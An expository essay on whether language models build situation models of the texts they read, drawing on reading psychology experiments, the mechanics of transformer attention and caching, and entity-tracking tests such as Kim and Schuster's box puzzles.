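# Do Language Models Build Situation Models or Improvise Surface Coherence?

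## What a situation model is and how a language model reads

A situation model is a mental representation of the situation a text describes, such as who is where, what has happened, and why, as distinct from a memory of the sentences themselves. The term comes from the psychology of reading, and researchers now also apply it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, and its writing is usually coherent. This may be because it represents the situation under discussion, or prediction may require only text that fits what came before. Deciding between these explanations requires some understanding of how people read and how language models work.

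### Wording, textbase, situation

Until the early 1980s most cognitive psychologists thought of understanding a text as building and storing a representation of the text. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, trace the change of view to two books of 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch define the situation model, in a passage that the psychologist Gernsbacher quotes, as a reader's mental representation of what the text is about: the people in it, what they do, what happens, and the situation as a whole. They did not give up the representation of the text. On their account a reader builds both, and the text side has two levels of its own, which makes three in all. A very short story is enough to tell them apart:

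> Anna puts a letter in her coat. She hangs the coat in the hall.

The lowest level is the wording, which Graesser and Zwaan call the surface code. They note that readers mostly keep it only for the clause they are reading. A reader who still remembers the wording can say that the text used "coat" and not "jacket".

The textbase is the level above the wording, and it represents the statements a text makes without their exact phrasing. Anna's story makes two statements, that Anna put the letter in the coat and that Anna hung the coat in the hall. The textbase also includes the few inferences a reader needs to connect them, such as that "she" is Anna, but little else.

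The situation model includes the fact that the letter is in the hall, which is not in the text. The reader infers it from knowing that what is in a coat goes where the coat goes. The reader can likewise infer that if Anna now leaves the house without her coat, she leaves without the letter. In the textbase, statements connect through a shared element (here, the coat) or a word like "because". Facts in the situation model connect by making one another more or less probable, as Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007) explain in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*.

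Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate what the top level adds with a schoolbook passage about the valves of the heart. A reader with only a correct textbase could recite the passage, and could even say that it was about valves, but could not work out anything about how the heart functions. Kintsch and Rawson also caution that the three levels are kinds of information, which a mind need not store in three separate places. Similarly, a language model could represent the situation without storing it in a separate place.

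A situation model also differs from a schema, which is the psychologists' term for general knowledge of how a kind of situation usually goes. In Zwaan and Radvansky's example, the schema covers restaurant visits in general, while the situation model covers one lunch on a particular Thursday. Language models undoubtedly know a lot about coats and pockets in general, but the dispute is over whether a model that has read about Anna represents where this particular letter is.

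A text can hold together without describing any situation. Zwaan and Radvansky use an example from the 1980s in which two Danish fishmongers come to blows, one of them has a cousin in prison, he once lived in Italy, his wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence picks up something from the one before, but together they don't describe a consistent situation. Surface coherence is this local fit between the parts of a text, whether or not a consistent situation lies behind them. Anna's story has surface coherence and also describes a situation, so fluent prose by itself is poor evidence either way.

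It helps to be exact about what keeping a situation up to date involves. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, uses stories much like Anna's, in which Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen and the text never mentions where the ball has gone. Liu splits the work in two. One part is to decide, at each sentence, which facts change and which carry over. The other is binding, which means representing what belongs to what: this ball to Mary, this letter to this coat. Put Anna's coat in Mary's place and Liu's rule for the letter's location after sentence $t$ becomes

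$$
\text{place}_t(\text{letter}) =
\begin{cases}
\text{place}_t(\text{coat}) & \text{if the letter is in the coat,}\\
\text{place}_{t-1}(\text{letter}) & \text{if nothing is carrying it.}
\end{cases}
$$

If Anna takes the letter out of the coat, lays it on a table and walks off with the coat, a situation model has to keep the letter on the table, even though the text doesn't state that it stayed there.

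### How a transformer reads

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (80 in the larger Llama 3 model).

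Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the token's vector. The running sum at one token position is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. In this description, the stream does no processing, and whatever one layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program generates text by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again.

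Attention is the only route by which one position affects another, so Anna's letter depends on it. At each attention layer every token gets a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which is the information filed under it. The token now being processed also gets a query. The layer compares the query $q_t$ at position $t$ with the key $k_s$ of each position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values $v_s$ in those proportions:

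$$
\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad
a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},
$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A layer contains many such attention heads side by side.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache is large, but the text and the model's weights determine everything in it. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, when a conversation moves to a different server, the new machine usually runs the transcript through the same model again and ends up with very nearly the same cache.

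The sums above include only positions $s \le t$, so no token can read from a later one. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token's key and value can therefore encode only what came before it. When the model processes "letter", it has seen only "Anna puts a letter", so the vectors at "letter" will never encode the hall, however long the story runs. Neither will the vectors at the second "coat", which comes three words before "hall". If a model represents the letter as being in the hall, it must do so at the word "hall" or later.

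Song and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "the old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. A person who misreads it can go back and reinterpret "old man". A standard transformer can only correct the misreading at later positions, so updating means writing a new version further along. The old version stays in the cache, where later tokens can still attend to it. Song and colleagues' own design lets some of the keys take in later words, and it predicts text somewhat better than a standard transformer.

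People forget the exact wording of a text within a clause or so, and a reader who hasn't worked out the situation by then will soon have little left to work it out from. A transformer, however, keeps vectors for every token in its context window, so it can work out the situation later.

### The tools and the types of model

A common method in research on these questions is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as where the letter is, out of a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone.

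Activation patching means overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different text, and observing the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For instance, Lincroft and colleagues copy a single activation from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, and the model then places the Colosseum in Paris.

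A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Three hypotheses about Anna's letter

Training penalises the model by the surprisal of each actual next word, $-\log P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i)$, which is large when the model gave that word a low probability. Nothing in this penalty refers directly to the things a text describes, such as letters or halls. Psychologists use the same quantity to predict how hard a word is for a human reader. In *Expectation-based Comprehension*, Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer object that the language models used for this purpose predict from linguistic experience and don't account for how a reader combines words with knowledge of the world. Their objection was to the models of the 2000s and 2010s. Whether a much larger network comes to represent situations because doing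 so improves its predictions is an empirical question, and there are three main possibilities.

Under **incremental updating**, the model revises a stored representation of the whole situation each time the text reports a change. By the full stop after "hall", it already represents the letter as being in the hall, even if no question follows. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, make this testable with puzzles in which objects move among seven boxes. A single vector, such as the residual stream at the last token, should encode the contents of all the boxes, whichever box the question is about. In Anna's case, a probe on the full stop should decode the letter's location as the hall. Patching the original run with the activations at that full stop from a run in which she hangs the coat in the cellar should move the model's answer towards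 the cellar.

**Assembly on demand.** The model works out the relevant part of the situation from earlier text only when a question requires it. At the end of the story, the cache holds enough information to recover that the letter went into the coat and the coat went into the hall, but the model has not combined these facts. When it is asked "Where is the letter?", attention from the question's tokens retrieves first the coat and then the hall. A probe for the letter's location should therefore fail on the full stop and succeed on the question. Patching the full stop should have little effect, since the question's tokens can attend directly to the original words.

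This can go wrong because attention at a given layer can only collect what the earlier token's vector contains by that layer. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied questions about a "bank" in a text that mentions fishing. If the question's tokens attend to "bank" before the layers have resolved it as a riverbank, the model is more likely to answer as though it were a financial bank, because the correct meaning arrives too late to affect the answer. In the Anna example, the corresponding error would be to answer that the letter is in the coat, without getting as far as the hall.

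**Word association** would mean that the model represents no situation at all, and its answer is whatever tends to follow words like these. Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers so small that they can do little else. With no layers, a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With one layer of attention, it can also learn that an earlier word and the current word together make a third more likely. If "letter" appeared earlier and the latest words are "in the", such a model might favour "envelope" or "drawer". It might also favour "hall", because that was the most recently mentioned place.

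Because "hall" is correct, Anna's story can't show whether a model is merely naming the last place mentioned. It could if Anna took the letter out again, left it on the kitchen table, and only then hung the coat in the hall. The hall would still be the last place mentioned, but the letter would be in the kitchen. A model that works by association would tend to get this wrong, while the other two hypotheses both predict "kitchen", barring slips.

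Question-and-answer tests can't show when a language model works out the situation a text describes. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests for a situation model by checking whether a language model gives a higher probability to an object's final location than to its starting one. A language model that updates the location as it reads would pass, but so would one that works it out only when the question arrives. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine what happens inside the language model.

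The word "improvising" can mislead because it covers two different processes. Suppose someone asks three shopkeepers for the day's takings. The first has kept a running total, the second adds up the receipts on the spot, and the third names a figure that sounds about right for a Tuesday. The second and third both improvise in a sense, but the second gives the right figure, which would change if the receipts were different. Similarly, when a model assembles an answer on demand, the events in the story determine the answer even though the model computes it late, whereas under word association they do not. Evidence that a model lacks a running total is therefore not evidence that it is guessing, and a single model may well keep running totals for some facts and work out others on demand.

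The answer bears on whether anything lasting underlies a model's words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the character a user seems to be talking to is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward far more than a transcript could preserve. By their count, a single prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The strength of their reply depends on what those links carry. If the model updates incrementally, itKeeps a standing view of the situation that its next sentence can match or contradict. If it assembles a view on demand, only notes and a fixed way of reading them last. If it relies on word association, Birch is close to right. The same uncertainty applies to a model's apparent traits and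 aims, which some attribute to an engine that generates characters and others to a single trained character.

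## Reading experiments: what people keep track of and what they skip

The three hypotheses about Anna's letter also apply to people. A reader might place the letter in the hall on reaching the word "hall", work out where it is only when asked, or rely on which words usually appear together. Psychologists have studied this experimentally for about fifty years. Their results matter for language models because it would be odd to fault a model for skipping something that human readers also skip.

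### Turtles, art treasures and a sweatshirt

The best-known experiment predates the term "situation model". In *Sentence memory*, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later memory test, the sentence ended in "beneath it" instead, and people often believed they had heard that version. They rarely made this mistake when the original sentence had the turtles resting *beside* the log. The pronoun change alters the textbase by the same amount in both cases. But if the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log, which isn't true if they are beside it. People seem to have remembered the layout but not the exact wording.

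The result may be less reliable than its fame suggests. Rachev repeated the experiment in Bulgarian in 2025 and found no significant difference between the two kinds of sentence, though the open-science group FORRT lists that outcome as uninformative in its replication atlas.

Fletcher and Chrysler ran a better-controlled test in 1990, which Frank (2004), in *Computational modeling of discourse comprehension*, considers compelling evidence for separate levels of representation. Their participants read ten stories, each of which ranked five things. In one, a man called George shows off his art treasures, which in order of price are a rug, a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue. George mentions that his wife was angry to learn that the necklace cost more than the carpet. Participants later saw this sentence without its last word and had to choose between two endings:

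- "Carpet" or "rug". Only the wording differs.
- "Carpet" or "painting". These make different statements, but both are true in the story, since the necklace cost more than either.
- "Carpet" or "vase". The vase cost more than the necklace, so this ending is false in the story.

Readers beat chance on "rug", did better on "painting" and did best on "vase". A textbase alone would not make "vase" easier to reject than "painting", so readers must also have represented the order of prices. Their above-chance score on "rug" shows that they still remembered some of the exact wording after ten stories.

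Both experiments test memory afterwards, so they can't show whether people worked out the situation while taking in the text or while answering. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in a study that Zwaan and Radvansky review, tested people closer to the moment of reading. In one version of a story, John puts on his sweatshirt before going jogging. In the other, he takes it off. Two sentences later the word "sweatshirt" appeared, and participants had to say whether it had occurred in the story. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off, although the word was equally far back in both texts. In another experiment, they also took longer to read a later sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt. John's sweatshirt is much like the letter in Anna's coat, because the text doesn't repeat that it goes where he goes.

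A sweatshirt that John is wearing matters more to a story about his run, so this result doesn't have to mean that readers had a mental map of where everything was.

Morrow, Bower and colleagues tested whether readers form something closer to a map. Participants memorised the plan of a building, such as a laboratory, with the objects in each room. They then read about someone walking through it and occasionally had to say whether two objects were in the same room. They answered fastest for objects in the character's current room, and more slowly for objects in the room the character had just left or in a room on the route that the text hadn't mentioned. Memory of the wording can't explain the effect for the unmentioned room. In a 1989 version, the character stayed put and only thought about another room, and participants became faster at judging objects in that room.

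But these readers had memorized the plan and knew they would keep being asked about rooms. Zwaan and Radvansky reviewed the literature in 1998 and found no strong evidence that readers keep track of space unless someone asks them to.

### Places on request, causes as a matter of course

People can build a spatial model when they have a use for one. In *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky (1992) gave some participants a description of a place as a walker would see it and others a description based on a map view. Both groups answered questions from both perspectives. On questions that required an inference, they were as fast and accurate from the new perspective as from the one they had read, so they were probably using something other than the text. They were also slower and less accurate on these questions than on questions about what the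 text stated, so they may have made some of the inferences only when asked.

People also seem to give up on a spatial model and fall back on the text when a description fits more than one situation. Mani and Johnson-Laird (1982) gave people descriptions of small arrangements of objects. Some descriptions fitted only one arrangement, for example "A is behind D, A is to the left of B, and C is to the right of B." Others put C to the right of A instead, which leaves open whether C is between A and B or to the right of both. After a description that fitted one arrangement, people remembered the gist and tended to mistake statements that followed from the description for ones it had contained. After an ambiguous description, they remembered less of the gist and more of the exact words.

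Readers track causes more regularly than some other kinds of information. Singer and colleagues had people read "Mark poured the bucket of water on the bonfire" and then "The bonfire went out." These people were then faster to answer whether water extinguishes fire than people who had read that Mark *placed* the bucket *by* the bonfire. The first pair of sentences makes sense only if the reader knows that water extinguishes fire, so readers had apparently just used that knowledge. Traxler, Bybee and Pickering tracked readers' eye movements and found that the word "because" prompts people to look for a causal link before they reach the end of the sentence. Zwaan and Radvansky conclude that readers follow causes routinely.

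Even this depends on why someone is reading. Singer and Halldorson used the sentence "Terry was unhappy with his dental health; he phoned the dentist", and another in which Terry was unhappy with his dental *bill*. Terry would be phoning for an appointment only in the first, and ordinary readers were faster after that sentence to confirm that dentists require appointments. The difference vanished when the experimenters told people to proofread, because they read every word without working out Terry's motives.

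One group of experiments does suggest that people sort facts by situation without being told to. Radvansky and colleagues had participants memorise unconnected sentences that each put an object in a place, such as a potted palm in a hotel, a potted palm in a museum, and a pay phone in the same museum. Participants took longer to verify a sentence when its object had appeared in several places, but not when its place had held several objects. A museum with many things in it is a single situation, whereas a palm in two buildings belongs to two situations, which compete in memory. The pattern held whether the sentences mentioned the object or the place first, and even when the experimenters asked people to organise the facts by object. This is good evidence about how people store facts they intend to keep, but few people read novels with that intention.

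### Five dimensions and two ways to update

Zwaan and Radvansky organise findings like these with the event-indexing model, a theory Zwaan had developed with Langston and Graesser. According to the theory, the reader builds a small model of the event each clause describes and labels that event on five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, cause and intention. The reader then attaches the event to a larger model of everything read so far. The more labels the new event shares with the relevant part of the larger model, the easier it is to attach.

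Zwaan and Radvansky give the example of a student called Peter, who takes the lift to the fifth floor to ask his professor about a draft. He knocks, and the professor looks up. Readers can easily connect these events because the knock has the same protagonist as the lift ride, comes shortly after it in the same building, serves Peter's original goal, and causes the professor to look up.

Which information is relevant depends on the dimension. For time, it is the latest event in the story. If the narrator breaks off after the knock to recall how Peter struggled with the draft last week, the knock is still the latest event, and the reader keeps it easy to recall for when the story resumes. For intention, it is any goal the character hasn't yet achieved, however long ago the text mentioned it. If Peter stopped to chat with a fellow student outside the lift, the reader would still have his visit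 to the professor in mind.

The theory predicts that readers will slow down where a dimension, such as time, changes. In experiments published in 1996, Zwaan compared sentences that began "a moment later" with ones that began "an hour later". People read the sentences with the longer jump more slowly, and afterwards were slower to recognise words from before the jump.

On the event-indexing account, a reader at such a point updates only the parts of the model that have changed. If Peter leaves the university and goes home, the reader updates his location but leaves his worry about the draft as it was. In event segmentation theory, developed by Zacks and colleagues, the reader replaces the whole model. *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating* (2025) explains that, on this theory, readers keep their current model as long as it predicts what comes next.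 When prediction fails, they perceive the end of one event and start a new model for the next.

Psychologists call the piecemeal version "incremental updating", a narrower sense than the term has in the hypothesis about language models. In both theories, the reader revises a stored model while reading rather than assembling one on demand.

*Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension* describes an experiment on whether readers update their model of a story piecemeal or start a new one at each event. Participants typed their thoughts while reading a long narrative, and later marked where they felt one event ended and another began. If readers update piecemeal, a change of place should prompt comments about place. If they start afresh, the beginning of a new event should also prompt comments about things that haven't changed. According to *Construction or updating?*,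 a 2024 paper on stories told in pictures, Kurby and Zacks have proposed that people do both, making small changes to the model within an event and replacing it at the event's boundary. This seems the most likely answer, and it means that even a careful reader's model of a long story isn't one continuous record. Readers have to retrieve some of what they knew in the last scene from memory if they need it in the next.

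### Kintsch's algorithm

None of this explains how a reader arrives at the right interpretation. In 1988 Walter Kintsch proposed a procedure, the construction-integration model, that was explicit enough to run on a computer. In the first phase, construction, each statement in the text calls up associated knowledge, whether or not it suits the context. Kintsch expected much of the result to be useless. In the second phase, integration, the items that support one another gain activation and the rest lose it.

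His example is a short text with an ambiguous pronoun. A lawyer discusses a case with a judge, and in the next sentence "he" announces that he will send the defendant to prison. "He" could be either man. Frank works through a version with seven propositions (units of meaning, roughly one statement each), but four are enough to show the method:

- D: the lawyer discussed the case with the judge.
- L: the lawyer will send the defendant to prison.
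- J: the judge will send the defendant to prison.
- S: the judge sentences the defendant.

D, L and J come from the text, and L and J are competing readings of it. J reminds the reader of S, which comes from general knowledge, but L brings nothing to mind because the reader knows of no lawyers who send people to prison.

D supports L and J equally, so its link to each has a weight of 0.7. L and J exclude each other, so their link has a weight of −1. The link between J and S has a weight of 0.5. Each proposition also has a link to itself with a weight of 1, which Kintsch left out in 1988 and included in a later version. At the start, the three text propositions each have an activation of 1/3, and S has none.

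Every cycle then repeats the same steps. Each proposition $p$ adds up the activation $x_q$ of all the propositions, multiplied by the weights $w_{pq}$ of their links to it. Negative totals become zero. Finally the program divides all the totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$
x_p^{\text{new}} = \frac{\max\left(0, \sum_q w_{pq}\, x_q\right)}{\sum_r \max\left(0, \sum_q w_{rq}\, x_q\right)}.
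$$

J starts the first cycle at 0.33, gains 0.7 × 0.33 from D, loses 0.33 to L and gets nothing yet from S. This leaves it with 0.23, the same as L. Dividing by the sum of the four totals, 1.43, puts both J and L at 0.16. But S received some activation from J in the first cycle and returns some of it in the second, which breaks the tie.

| Proposition | Start | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 4 cycles | 8 cycles | Settled |
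|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: they discussed the case | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| L: the lawyer will send | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| J: the judge will send | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| S: the judge sentences | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

After eight cycles the program has rejected the lawyer. It has no rule about who may imprison whom, only one extra association on the judge's side and a strong link that keeps both readings from staying active together. So association and understanding are less opposed than they seem. In Kintsch's procedure, association supplies the raw material, and the selection that follows turns it into an interpretation of this text.

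Frank still criticizes the model harshly, partly on technical grounds. In the full version without self-links, modestly reducing four of the weights stops the model from ever settling. It alternates forever between a state in which both the lawyer and the judge say they will send the defendant to prison and a state in which neither says so.

His more serious complaint is that the model was meant to explain how readers find the one relevant fact among everything they know, but the person running the model does this for it. Schmalhofer and colleagues used it on a story in which an actress falls from the roof of a 14-storey building. The proposition that she is dead becomes highly active if the next sentence has her orphaned daughters suing the studio, but not if it has the director chatting. The researchers had added "the actress is dead" to the network themselves, because they knew what was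 coming. If the story had said that she left hospital after two weeks, they would have had to add "wounded".

That knowledge makes a large difference to how much readers recall. Schneider and Körkel gave schoolchildren a text about a football match. Third-graders who knew the game recalled 54% of the text's ideas, compared with 42% for seventh-graders who had four more years of reading practice but didn't know the game.

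### The case that readers do less

McKoon and Ratcliff argued in 1992 that researchers had overestimated how much readers infer. On their minimalist hypothesis, a reader connects each statement to the one or two before it, and beyond that draws only inferences that rest on easily available information, which is either stated in the text or well-known general knowledge. Such a reader would follow Anna from sentence to sentence but might never consider the letter again.

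Graesser, Singer and Trabasso replied in 1994 with the constructionist hypothesis. They held that readers try to explain what they read, and that explanations often require information from much further back than two sentences. When a character does something on purpose, for example, the reader searches memory for the larger goal that the action serves.

The dispute between the minimalists and their opponents has been hard to settle. Noordman and Vonk objected that the minimalists have no independent way to tell which general knowledge counts as well known, so they can call almost any inference easy after the fact. Noordman and Vonk's own experiments count against any fixed rule about which inferences readers make. Readers of an explanatory text who didn't already know the relevant facts failed to make inferences the text required, even those needed to connect one sentence to the next. Other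 readers who didn't know the facts did make the inferences when they had a reason to, such as questions to answer or inconsistencies to look for. Keenan and colleagues added that whether an experiment detects an inference depends heavily on its method.

Memory-based accounts instead hold that distant information comes back to readers when something in the current sentence resembles it, without readers searching for it. Albrecht and Myers tested this in 1995 with a story about a ship's captain. The captain sits at his large desk and must finish an inventory before his shore leave can begin, but passengers interrupt him to report a theft. He leaves the desk covered with inventory forms. Several sentences about the thief follow. Then the captain returns to his office, sits down at his large desk, and is ready to start his leave.

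The inventory isn't done, so he can't be done either. Readers read the end of this story more slowly than readers of a version in which he had finished the inventory. In a third version the inventory was still unfinished, so the ending was still contradictory, but the text didn't mention the large desk when he came back. Without that cue, readers read the ending faster than readers of the original did, as though nothing were wrong.

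Myers and O'Brien built a computer model of this process, in which activation spreads from the current sentence to linked items earlier in the text and the four most active items stay in working memory. When Frank ran it, mentioning the desk did help reactivate the inventory, but so did a sentence about the thief that was unrelated to both. The model also took 1,977 cycles to process the last two sentences whether or not the text mentioned the desk, so it did not reproduce the slower reading that had prompted the idea. The experiment is better than the model, and it is the closest human counterpart to assembly on demand, because readers had all they needed to notice the problem but noticed it only if a detail in the text reminded them of the earlier information.

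Readers also make mistakes within a single sentence. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," many people answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the deer is what ran and the sentence doesn't state what he was hunting. Fernanda Ferreira calls this "good-enough" comprehension, in which people settle for an interpretation that suits their purpose even if the grammar rules it out. In a better-known case, many people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most readers accept Moses because he fits the general picture of an Old Testament figure with a long beard and instructions from God. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people make such errors even when warned.

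### Mary orders a cheeseburger

Albrecht and O'Brien's 1993 experiment seems at first to clearly support the constructionists. In its most famous story, a woman called Mary is a strict vegetarian in one version and loves junk food in the other. After several sentences about other things, both versions say, "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries." The line follows naturally from the sentence before it, so a reader who checked only for local fit would have no reason to slow down.

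People took longer to read that Mary ordered a cheeseburger if the story had earlier described her as a vegetarian. Since the words were the same, the delay had to come from what readers had kept of the earlier passage. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) take the delay to show that readers have access to a model of the whole story and integrate new information into it as they go. In *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information*, Rizzella and O'Brien (2024) found that readers also slowed at once on a sentence that conflicted with events in a character's future, provided that information about those events was readily available.

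Albrecht and O'Brien timed whole sentences, so they could not tell whether readers reacted at the word "cheeseburger" or only at the end of the sentence. In 2000, Guzman and Klin split the critical sentence over two lines and found a reliable delay only on the second line, after the contradiction. The first line as a whole took 55 milliseconds longer to read, but this difference was not statistically significant. Van Berkum and colleagues recorded brain activity. When a story had implied that Jane's brother was quick, the word "slow" produced the N400, an electrical response that typically follows a word that fits its context poorly. The same sentence did not produce this effect without the story.

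Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, also objected to the earlier evidence because the critical word often came last in its sentence. They had 30 people read 16 passages one word at a time. One passage had a singer called Carly standing at the side of the stage in one version and at the centre in the other. A few sentences later, she "moved to the centre of the stage". Readers who had been told she was already at the centre slowed down on that phrase, well before the sentence ended.

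Carly's passage also helps with the objection that readers of Mary's could stumble over "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" because the words clash, without picturing anyone in a restaurant. In Carly's passage, word association should have the opposite effect, because the readers who slowed down had already read the phrase "centre of the stage", and repetition normally makes words easier to read. The difficulty comes from the situation, since nobody can move to where she already is. Hess, Foss and Carroll reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by measuring how quickly people could read aloud the last word of a sentence. They found that the word's fit with the situation mattered more than its associations with the words before it.

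Slower reading is good evidence that earlier events affect how people process the current sentence, but much weaker evidence that they know something is wrong. Singer and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a set of contradictory stories. In one experiment, the contradictions slowed readers down in the usual way. In another, readers of the same stories judged after every sentence whether it was consistent with everything so far, and they accepted nearly half of the contradictions as consistent.

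Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task with 180 people and 20 stories. In one story, two old men watch some people playing a card game in the park, and later one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. Participants flagged 57% of such contradictions. They flagged only about 4% of the same sentences in consistent versions of the stories, so they weren't answering at random. Seven people answered "consistent" every time, but leaving them out would raise the 57% only to about 59%. Participants missed the remaining contradictions even though they had studied an example at the start and had to check every sentence for more.

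After participants had read all 20 stories, Frick and Schüler asked them about the critical detail in each, such as which game the men in the park had been playing. For contradictory stories without pictures, 66% of the answers gave the detail from the first mention, 19% gave the one from the second, and 12% were "both". Readers apparently tended to form a view of the scene early and leave out the later detail. If they had updated their view with each sentence, the later detail should have replaced the earlier one or at least been added to it.

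O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val theory allows for this. In this theory, earlier information becomes active, the reader links it to the current sentence, and a rough comparison of features checks the link. These steps are automatic, and readers move on as soon as the text seems coherent enough, even if the check is still running. That would explain why the delay often spills over into the next sentence, and how a contradiction can slow people down without their noticing it.

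Some experiments found that readers slow down at an apparent contradiction even when the text has already explained it. Suppose the story adds that Mary ignores her diet when she eats out. The cheeseburger then fits the story, and a reader who has fully updated their situation model should have no trouble with it. Albrecht and O'Brien found that this kind of qualification reduced the delay but didn't remove it. O'Brien and colleagues obtained similar results in 1998 and concluded that outdated information stays active in memory and continues to interfere. Zwaan and Madden disputed this in 2004, after finding no such difficulty with stories that they considered better constructed. If O'Brien is right, readers keep the old information about Mary alongside the new, much as a transformer's cache keeps both versions of a fact.

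### How much to expect

A person who has just read about Anna may well not know where the letter is. Readers who think the letter is important, or who expect a question about it, will probably have mentally moved it to the hall along with the coat. Others may leave it where the text last mentioned it until someone asks, then work out the answer from the coat's location. They still understand the text by using a situation model, but the model is partial. It includes causes and goals more reliably than places, and readers fill in some of the rest when they need it.

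People therefore don't meet the strong standard of incremental updating, which requires revising the whole situation model at every sentence. A language model that failed to represent the letter's location by the end of the sentence would be doing no worse than many readers. Missing a contradiction would not show that it had no situation model either, since people who are looking for contradictions miss four in ten. Researchers have since given language models similar stories, including Mary's.

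A model's success also needs cautious interpretation. Readers of the captain story needed the mention of a desk to remind them of an inventory they had read about a minute earlier. A transformer still has the whole text in its cache, so it can answer questions about a story better than people can, even when it has worked out less of the situation in advance.

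## Tests of whether models can say where things ended up

The most direct way to check whether a language model has followed a story is to ask it where something is at the end. The best-known test of this kind, in Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), uses numbered boxes instead of a story so that a model can't rely on what it may have learned in training about where things usually end up, such as eggs in bowls.

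### Seven boxes

Each puzzle starts with a list of what the boxes contain. In one of them, Box 2 contains a guitar, Box 3 an egg, a mirror and a sheet, and Box 6 a glass and a knife, while the other four boxes have contents of their own. Five changes follow:

1. The glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4.
2. A gift goes into Box 5.
3. The guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6.
4. Some milk goes into Box 4.
5. The mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3.

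The model then has to complete a sentence about what is in Box 6. The correct answer is the guitar and the knife. One of the changes explicitly puts the guitar in the box, but the knife appears only in the opening list, so the model has to combine that list with the changes to conclude that the knife is still there after the glass has gone. Kim and Schuster accept an answer only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

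A full puzzle has twelve changes. Kim and Schuster ask about all seven boxes at the start and after every change, for a total of 91 questions. Each change affects at most two boxes, which leaves many questions about untouched boxes that a model can answer by copying from the opening list. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, scored 98% on untouched boxes in these puzzles and 4% on the rest.

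For this reason, Kim and Schuster count only the boxes whose contents have changed as evidence of tracking. They had found that most of the success reported in an earlier study of models' activations came from trivial cases. They also compare each model with a program that guesses at random from the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. This program is much harder to beat than one that guesses from all the objects in the puzzle.

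GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, mostly repeated the opening list, as did the smaller Flan-T5 models. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guessing program. It got a box's contents exactly right more than a quarter of the time, even after seven changes to that box. Kim and Schuster then compared several versions of the two OpenAI models to explain the difference. All the GPT-3.5 versions had trained on large amounts of computer code, while the GPT-3 versions had trained mainly on ordinary text. Training on human feedback couldn't explain the difference, because one GPT-3.5 version did well without it. Kim and Schuster suggest that models learn tracking from code because a programmer has to know the value of each variable at each point, much as the task requires knowing the contents of each box.

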